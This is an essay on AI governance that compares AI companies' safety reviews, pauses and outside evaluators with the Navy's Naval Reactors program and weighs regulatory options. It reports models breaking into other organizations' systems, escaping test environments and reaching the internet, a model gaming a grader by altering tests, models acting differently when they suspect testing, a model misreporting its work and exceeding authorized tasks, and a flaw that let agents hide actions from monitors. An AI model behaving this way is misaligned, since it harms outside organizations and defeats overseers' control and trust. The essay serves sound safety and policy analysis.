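Companies also have to look past the most convenient cause. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for telling Congress that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin noted that the company later backed away from this. A naval critique allows several causes for one event. Even if a misconfigured test made a break-in possible, the company still needs to ask why the model broke in and kept going.

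METR has proposed that investigators of such incidents read the transcripts, interview employees, and study whether training encouraged the behavior. That would be a good standard procedure for minor incidents as well, with less work on each.

People must also believe that reporting is safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

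Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could discourage reporting either way. An employee who finds a fault doesn't know exactly what they may disclose, and has just seen three people lose their jobs in a dispute over disclosure. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what its employees may tell evaluators without permission.

### Outside monitors on site

The AI industry's version of a Naval Reactors field office is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

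Anthropic let in a team from METR in October. A month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception. The terms vary a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Naval field office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | – | 4 months | 6 weeks | Permanent |
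| People | 6 | 6 | – | 6 to 70 |
| Whom they can talk to | Employees, much as colleagues would | Employees OpenAI has approved, and others if OpenAI is told | Researchers OpenAI has approved | People doing the work, usually unannounced |
| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that METR can criticize | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence | A report on released models only, with similar redactions | Nothing, but the director reads their reports |
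| Can they stop unsafe work? | No such power reported | No such power reported | No such power reported | Yes |

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares giving METR, an NGO, employee access to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for an agency with legal power over the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR also cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

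OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the AI safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for this kind of evaluation, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

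OpenAI's restriction on conversations is probably the most damaging. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI, the company under review, formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can disclose if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Rickover, by contrast, let field office assistants report to him in their own words.

The review of the Hugging Face break-in shows how short visits limit outside reviewers. OpenAI first gave the three researchers two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Someone who worked there permanently would have had months to learn which records existed.

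Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they admitted that their judgment calls took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, whereas a naval inspector has no reason to worry that a harsh report will end inspections.

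Still, outsiders with enough access can correct a company's public account. Between August and October 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, in a project separate from the embedded team's work. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

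Other people can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. That worry is reasonable and much like the Navy's case for secrecy. A second evaluator with the same access could check the redacted evidence without publishing it.

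Funding is another problem. METR is funded by donations, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and equipment. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. A company that pays its evaluator could commit several years of funding in advance, so that an unwelcome report wouldn't cost the evaluator its income.

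### A decision to release a model

Suppose a company has trained a model that can work on customers' computer systems for hours without help, and wants to release it on 1 June. One engineer is responsible for the claim that the model won't try to get around the people and software supervising it. Following Naval Reactors practice, he writes the release letter he thinks the chief executive should send and lists the people who must concur.

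Apollo Research, in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), set out four claims that a developer must be able to make about such behavior, which it calls subversion. In this fictional company, a different person signs for each, and a second team reviews the whole argument:

| Who signs | What the signer must be satisfied of | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Head of training | Training didn't reward subversion | Signs after correcting a fault |
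| Head of testing | Strong tests found no tendency toward it | Signs with a comment |
| Head of internal security | The model never tried it while the company's own staff used it | Signs |
| Head of monitoring | The monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Signs for a limited release only |
| Head of the second team | The argument holds as a whole | Refuses and writes a dissent |

The head of training finds that one scoring program gave the model full marks for tasks it had "finished" by altering the test. Her team fixes the program and trains the model for another week. That is a substantial change, so the head of testing has to repeat his tests. The process has worked well so far, though it has added about two weeks.

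In the repeated tests, the model attempts nothing forbidden in 3,000 runs. The upper bound on its rate of attempts, calculated as for the Navy's accident record, is 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If customers start 200,000 tasks a day, the model could make up to 200 attempts a day. The monitors caught 95 percent of the attempts that engineers planted, so ten a day could get through.

In the valve example, a reviewer could compare 8 seconds with a limit of 10. Reviewers of this letter can't make that kind of comparison, because the company hasn't set an acceptable number of undetected attempts. A number alone wouldn't be enough, since one attempt might delete a log while another broke into a hospital. The head of testing signs the letter but comments that somebody must set a limit. The head of monitoring will accept ten undetected attempts a day as a worst case only if the model can't reach anything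 important.

The second team objects instead that in 300 of the 3,000 runs, the model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. If the model behaves better when its reasoning identifies a possible test, those runs are poor evidence, and the same may be true of other runs where the written reasoning doesn't mention one. Running 30,000 tests would lower the upper bound to 1 in 10,000 only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in real work.

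The chief executive therefore can't settle the dispute just by ordering a longer test, as the director could with the valve. She might approve the model for 50 customers, block its access to outside networks, have people read a sample of its transcripts, and reconsider in a month. The letter would record the second team's dissent and her reasons for going ahead.

By the time reviewers sign off on a model, the training group has a better version, but the signatures apply to the old one. If a full review takes five weeks and a new version arrives every four, the reviewers will never catch up. The company could freeze one version for release, or define in advance which changes are too small to need a new review. Freezing is safer, because people in a hurry will classify too many changes as small.

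The letter should also have gone out much earlier. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use in only some cases, though OpenAI says its other internal practices go beyond the framework. A company following the Naval Reactors example would require signatures before a new model first ran with access to the company's systems, and again before release.

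### No physics and no specification

The main technical objection to copying the Navy is that AI models are harder to predict than reactors. A reactor engineer works from physics that applies to every reactor, so she can calculate the decay heat of a core that nobody has built and specify the cooling it will need. Nobody can calculate from a model's training how often it will try to switch off a monitor, so reviewers have to run the model and watch. They learn mostly about the situations they thought to test.

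A reactor reviewer also has a written specification, and can check a valve's timing against it with a stopwatch. AI companies have written thresholds, but experts can study the same company and disagree about whether it has crossed one. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already crossed the line its policy draws at "dramatic acceleration". If that line were at exactly 2 times, METR's range would include values on both sides of it.

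Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. The same collaboration found that, as training continues, models can increasingly favor what the grader wants over what the user asked for. Such a model could pass an exam for much the same reason as the sailors with the Pencil Files did.

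Machines have behaved differently during tests before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Regulators responded partly by measuring emissions on the road. AI companies can also monitor models in real use, but they would discover some failures only after the damage or error had occurred.

Finally, reviewers have little time to become experts on any one model. Naval reactor designs stay in use for decades, but someone reviewing an AI model may have a few months before the next one is released with abilities that the old tests didn't cover.

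In an online discussion of high-reliability organizations among people interested in AI risk, one participant thought most lessons from aviation and medicine wouldn't transfer, because those fields are well understood and checklists there are worth the effort. He expected AI companies that adopted expensive, unsuitable practices to go through the motions and then get used to ignoring them. He still favored a culture of reporting faults, and thought companies could learn from cases where junior aircrew were too timid to correct the captain.

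His prediction is plausible. If the fictional company required five signatures every four weeks and nobody could say what a signature meant, people would soon sign without reading. One reason to doubt his judgment is that he also considered nuclear plants easy to manage, and the accident at Three Mile Island suggests they are not.

### Learning the specification

Early reactor engineers lacked experience too, and they wrote their specifications as they learned. If they had waited for the technology to mature before asking people to justify their decisions, they would have missed the years when the most important decisions were made.

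Several evaluators take roughly this view of AI. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls its principles a minimal starting point. Transluce likewise calls its six weeks at OpenAI a first step.

The person who started the online discussion also thought some of the methods would transfer, but he noted that people running nuclear plants and aircraft carriers repeat roughly the same tasks and soon learn when they have made a mistake. AI research gives less reliable feedback. He later cited a group of hospitals that took about eight years to become much safer, and concluded that AI companies needed to start immediately. The hospitals' figures, which he didn't fully trust, are a weak basis for a timetable, but habits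 do take years to change.

The reply is only partly right. Rickover's engineers lacked experience with ships' reactors, but they had measurements of how neutrons behaved in uranium and water. They could run a full-sized prototype in Idaho and take it apart to look for wear, and being tested did not change how the prototype behaved. They also added large safety margins when they were unsure.

Technical skepticism requires only claims that people can challenge, not a complete theory. A company could state in its safety case that nobody knows how the model behaves when it is sure it isn't being tested. That would be a poor reason to release the model widely, but it would give the next reviewer a specific question to investigate.

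Companies can also build safety margins around a model they don't understand. The fictional chief executive did this when she blocked access to outside networks. Reviewers can't predict everything a model will try, but network engineers can write a specification for a sealed test environment, and a second team can attack it before the model runs there. Claude models got out of environments that should have been sealed, so in that case Anthropic had an ordinary system to inspect. This protection weakens once the model is on sale, because customers want it to have access to their email, their files and the internet.

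## Stopping work when competitors continue

The fictional chief executive who limited her model to 50 customers for a month also has to consider her competitors. If one of them sells a similar model without restrictions during that month, many of her customers may leave. Rickover never had this problem, because the Navy couldn't buy a submarine reactor from anyone else while Electric Boat tore out suspect pipe.

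### The competition argument

This difference is the basis for an argument that AI companies can't copy the Navy's willingness to stop. A promise to halt is believable only if the organization can survive the delay. Naval Reactors could survive delays because it had no rival competing for its customer. AI companies have rivals, so their promises to halt will weaken once keeping them becomes expensive.

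Thomas (2026) writes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that when a company spends more on safety, it releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors it needs to pay for the computing for its next generation of models.

A company might carry on even when stopping would be better overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-week pause lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cause $400 billion of damage, of which the company would bear $50 billion. The pause is worth $4 billion to everyone together, but only $0.5 billion to the company. If pausing while competitors continue would cost the company $2 billion, mostly from customers switching to them, it will keep working.

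If every company had to pause at once, customers couldn't switch to a competitor, and the cost of pausing might fall to $0.3 billion. The company would then gain from the pause, so it should welcome a rule that binds everybody. But if it expected to bear only $20 billion of the damage, the pause would be worth just $0.2 billion to it, less than its cost, and it would oppose even a universal rule. Thomas thinks AI companies will discount their liability for a catastrophe in this way because they couldn't pay the full bill. Removing the competition would therefore solve only part of the problem.

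### What a delay costs

An AI company can probably survive a short delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The share sale in November raised another $81 billion. Starting a training run six weeks late won't bankrupt such a company, especially while it keeps selling its existing models. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it needs its revenue to keep growing.

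A company that pauses is more likely to lose its lead than to become insolvent. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it in six weeks, unless it made up some of the time later, as Electric Boat did with Nautilus.

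A company loses more progress to the same delay when its models are improving faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, a six-week delay now loses the company as much progress as a 12-week delay did then. Reviewers also have twice as much change to keep up with, so the need for pauses grows too.

Customers seem to move between AI companies. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a poor third quarter in 2026, partly because people disliked some of its models and OpenAI had released a strong one. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in those three months. In a market growing that fast, a company can fall behind for a while without shrinking.

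Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that the effect is large. A more worrying passage, in Mowshowitz's reading, is the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. If that is true, Anthropic could remain competitive after stopping for six weeks but not after stopping for two years.

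Investors could also object to long halts. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety. They don't seem to have minded a short delay, since Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the six-week postponement. But the rise doesn't prove that they liked it, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the personal blog Tech Trenches.

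*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that caution can also help a company compete, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits his account, although OpenAI's terms turned out to be more restrictive.

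Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He also worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, giving other companies a false idea of what matters in recruiting. Even if Amodei is right, this sort of competition will more easily spread practices that require little sacrifice. A rival can let in six evaluators without delaying anything, but it would have to give up part of its lead to copy a long halt.

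### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The best evidence for the competition argument is a change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

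The company was open about the reason. Thomas quotes its explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The naval rule requires a mechanic to stop when a gauge reading doesn't match the procedure, whatever other shipyards are doing. A company whose rule for stopping depends on having a lead is least likely to stop when the race is closest, which is also when its staff will be most tempted to accept weak evidence.

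A reasonable defense of the change is that if the most careful company stops and less careful ones continue, the world may end up with the same dangerous technology and worse people in charge of it. But every company can think of itself as the careful one. A company that accepts this defense should at least say how large a lead over its competitors would allow it to stop, so that outsiders can tell when the defense no longer applies.

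Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work while competitors continued. They did so within months of April 2026, when Thomas concluded that the competitive structure left Anthropic "no choice", so his conclusion was too strong.

### The halts of 2026

Several of these halts involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Anthropic's November delay affected pretraining, the first stage.

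| Halt | Trigger | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Reinforcement learning for models intended for release |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently its models' break-ins during tests | Several weeks | Higher-risk training environments |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models |
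| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | Indefinite when announced | The public release of one model |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |

In every case the company itself decided to stop. Three of the five halts followed an incident.

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic described its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. Anthropic also halted outside cybersecurity tests.

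OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

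The September pause led OpenAI to find other escape routes besides the original configuration error. Those routes would have stayed open if it had just corrected that error and carried on. A naval critique is supposed to work the same way.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to a halt for safety without an accident. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

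OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to be without a new model, but it had other products. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that the company had introduced GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and had promised others soon. Rickover had a similar advantage when he gave up on sodium reactors, because he already had a water-cooled one at sea.

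No incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. Amodei said the company had postponed pretraining from November to January to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. He said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Most of them may have been trivial, so the count is a poor measure of the danger, but it suggests that the systems needed work.

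Anthropic has also held back finished models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Tech Trenches, it had earlier withheld its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. If his estimate is right, that was a much bigger sacrifice than six weeks.

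These cases show that a company with competitors can stop work, but they are weaker evidence of how it would behave under real pressure. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some training after their models had broken into other people's systems, so neither was the only one losing time. Officials and the public were watching closely, and carrying on would have had its own drawbacks. None of the five halts took a model away from customers already using it, whereas the owner of Peach Bottom lost the plant's output for about two years.

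### Deciding when to start again

When a shipyard tests a naval reactor, any one of several people can stop the work, but four organizations have to agree before anyone changes the procedure. At the AI companies, the same organization that wants to resume work decides whether resuming is safe.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so the public couldn't question the decision for three weeks. Outsiders also had some reason to doubt its repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those that affected its safeguards in production, but they hadn't verified this.

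Tech Trenches makes a similar objection to Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and Anthropic alone judges when the security work is good enough. The blog accepts that the company probably did move the date. The October prospectus already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk protects investors against an invented delay, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the delay was long enough.

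The embedded METR team could fill part of this gap. Anthropic could show it the planned start date and a list of conditions for starting, and METR could report whether Anthropic had met those conditions. Anthropic would still decide whether to start, but would find it harder to lower the conditions quietly as January approached.

Anthropic has also introduced a policy that Amodei calls an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify for the exemption. Making a model better at finding bugs, for example, could improve both its security work and its ability to build the next model.

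Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The difference between what Anthropic will do alone and what its chief executive thinks every company should do gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a company's caution. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Anthropic may lengthen its wait later, so the difference could partly reflect a cautious start to an untested practice.

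### An industry body

If AI companies can manage short halts alone but not long ones, they need another source of the protection from competition that Naval Reactors got from its monopoly. One proposal is an industry body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American utilities inspect and rate one another's plants.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argued that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and that the nuclear industry offers them a blueprint for self-regulation. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) drew lessons from nuclear power and aviation, and concluded that voluntary bodies could play an important part in AI safety by using the companies' own expertise and resources. It made recommendations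 to national regulators as well as to the industry.

The AI industry already has a possible starting point in the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates work on risk among its members. Thomas notes that every major American developer except xAI belongs to it.

An INPO for AI could spread lessons quickly. For example, after OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in widely used software, such a body could have told every other company which flaws to look for, then checked whether they had fixed them. Companies lose little by sharing this information, because an escape at one company causes problems for all of them.

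It would be much worse at stopping work. As with the utilities, an accident at one AI company can hurt the others, but AI companies are also under pressure to keep up with one another. Bhardwaj himself points out that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. A utility had no such reason to copy a badly run neighbor.

Like INPO at Peach Bottom, an AI industry body couldn't order a member to stop. It might not even be free to organize a slowdown, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from restricting supply together. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination on pace are legally difficult and would need government support.

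### A self-regulator with legal power

Thomas wants to solve both problems by giving the industry body legal authority under a government agency. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Firms must belong to it to trade securities. FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals.

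In his version for AI, Congress would require every company above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum and would create an agency to supervise it. Each company would have a seat on the Forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Small changes to a test could take effect at once, subject to later review, and larger ones would take months. Both would be faster than waiting for Congress to revise a law each time models improved.

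Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The company must then submit further test results before releasing it. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum does nothing, the agency could go to court itself, provided Congress gave it that power. No company loses customers by obeying, because its competitors have to pass the same tests.

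The main objection is that the companies would have too much influence over their own regulator. Thomas expects only about a dozen members, each with a great deal of political influence. He replies that the public can watch a dozen companies more closely than thousands of brokers, and that lobbying already gives the companies influence less visibly. Both points are fair, but the industry members of a small board will also have conflicts of interest. When the board votes on whether to suspend a model, most of them will work for companies that would profit from the suspension, and nearly all of them will benefit from easier tests. Independent directors would need a majority, and enough technical staff of their own to know when the industry members were wrong.

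Thomas's proposed rules also focus on what happens before a model reaches the public. They would do little about an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened inside a company before release. A self-regulator that copied the Navy would need the power to stop a training run.

### Laws and audits

Governments could also set the rules directly. Amodei proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and the 60-to-90-day wait. According to ABC News, he also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. States could exceed the federal requirements. He would keep companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules, and a company that bears more of the cost of an accident has more reason to stop.

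The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a useful contrast. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signing together should help, since each company knows that its main rivals have made the same promises. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company that found it too expensive could drop it for the reason Anthropic gave in February for changing its own policy.

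Laws that provide for outside audits, such as Illinois's SB 315, at least make inspection compulsory. An auditor can establish that a company has broken its own safety rules, but the finding doesn't stop the work unless somebody has the power to act on it. Auditors criticized the funding of NASA's safety office in 1990, and NASA didn't act on the criticism until after it lost the shuttle Columbia.

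The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. This is closer to the power the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used at Peach Bottom. But the Act applies to models on the European market, so it is less useful for stopping a training run in California. Thomas also points out that the Act leaves technical standards to private bodies made up mostly of industry people, because regulators need their knowledge.

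A national law can remove the competition between American companies, but it can't bind a company in China. If the United States is six months ahead, and a 60-to-90-day wait for each new model delays progress by its full length, two or three models would use up the lead. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and favors export controls on advanced chips to preserve it.

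Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this isn't nearly enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

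The disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. If companies mainly need to fix network flaws and test their monitors, they can do much of the work during halts of a few weeks or months, which a national law could require. But if nobody knows how to make a far more capable model trustworthy, a domestic law would provide only a little more time. The incidents of 2026 involved both kinds of problem, since the agents got out through ordinary software flaws but had also chosen to look for a way out.

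National law still seems the best of these options for halts of a few months. A regulator could order every American company to stop, and an industry body could help it decide where to look, much as INPO and the Commission helped each other. The regulator would also have to be willing to use its power promptly, unlike the Commission at Davis-Besse.

### A single government project

The most direct way to copy the Navy's monopoly would be to create one for AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. The aim was to beat China, but a single project with secure funding and no domestic competitors could also stop for six months without losing customers. Its director could settle disputes about safety for the whole country,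 and its engineers could spend long careers on the same problems.

A national project with a monopoly would still have a foreign rival, and having a monopoly would not make its leaders cautious. The Soviet navy and the US Army had no commercial competitors either, and both had fatal reactor accidents. A project that Congress created to win a race might face more pressure to continue than a company does.

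Concentrated power is a more serious objection. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson warned that merging the leading projects would leave fewer independent groups able to check one another. Naval Reactors' monopoly covers the engines of about 80 ships and gives its director very little power over anything else. The director of an AI project could control systems able to break into computer networks, influence public opinion and do the work of large numbers of officials. If the director misused them, other American organizations might have no comparable systems for detecting or resisting the misuse.

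The public would probably also learn much less about AI accidents than it does now. Outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report, and the two companies have tested each other's models. A government project would almost certainly classify work of this kind. Secrecy already prevents outsiders from judging most technical decisions at Naval Reactors, even though the program has decades of operating experience and publishes measurements of radiation in harbors. An AI project would begin without a comparable operating record or published measurements.
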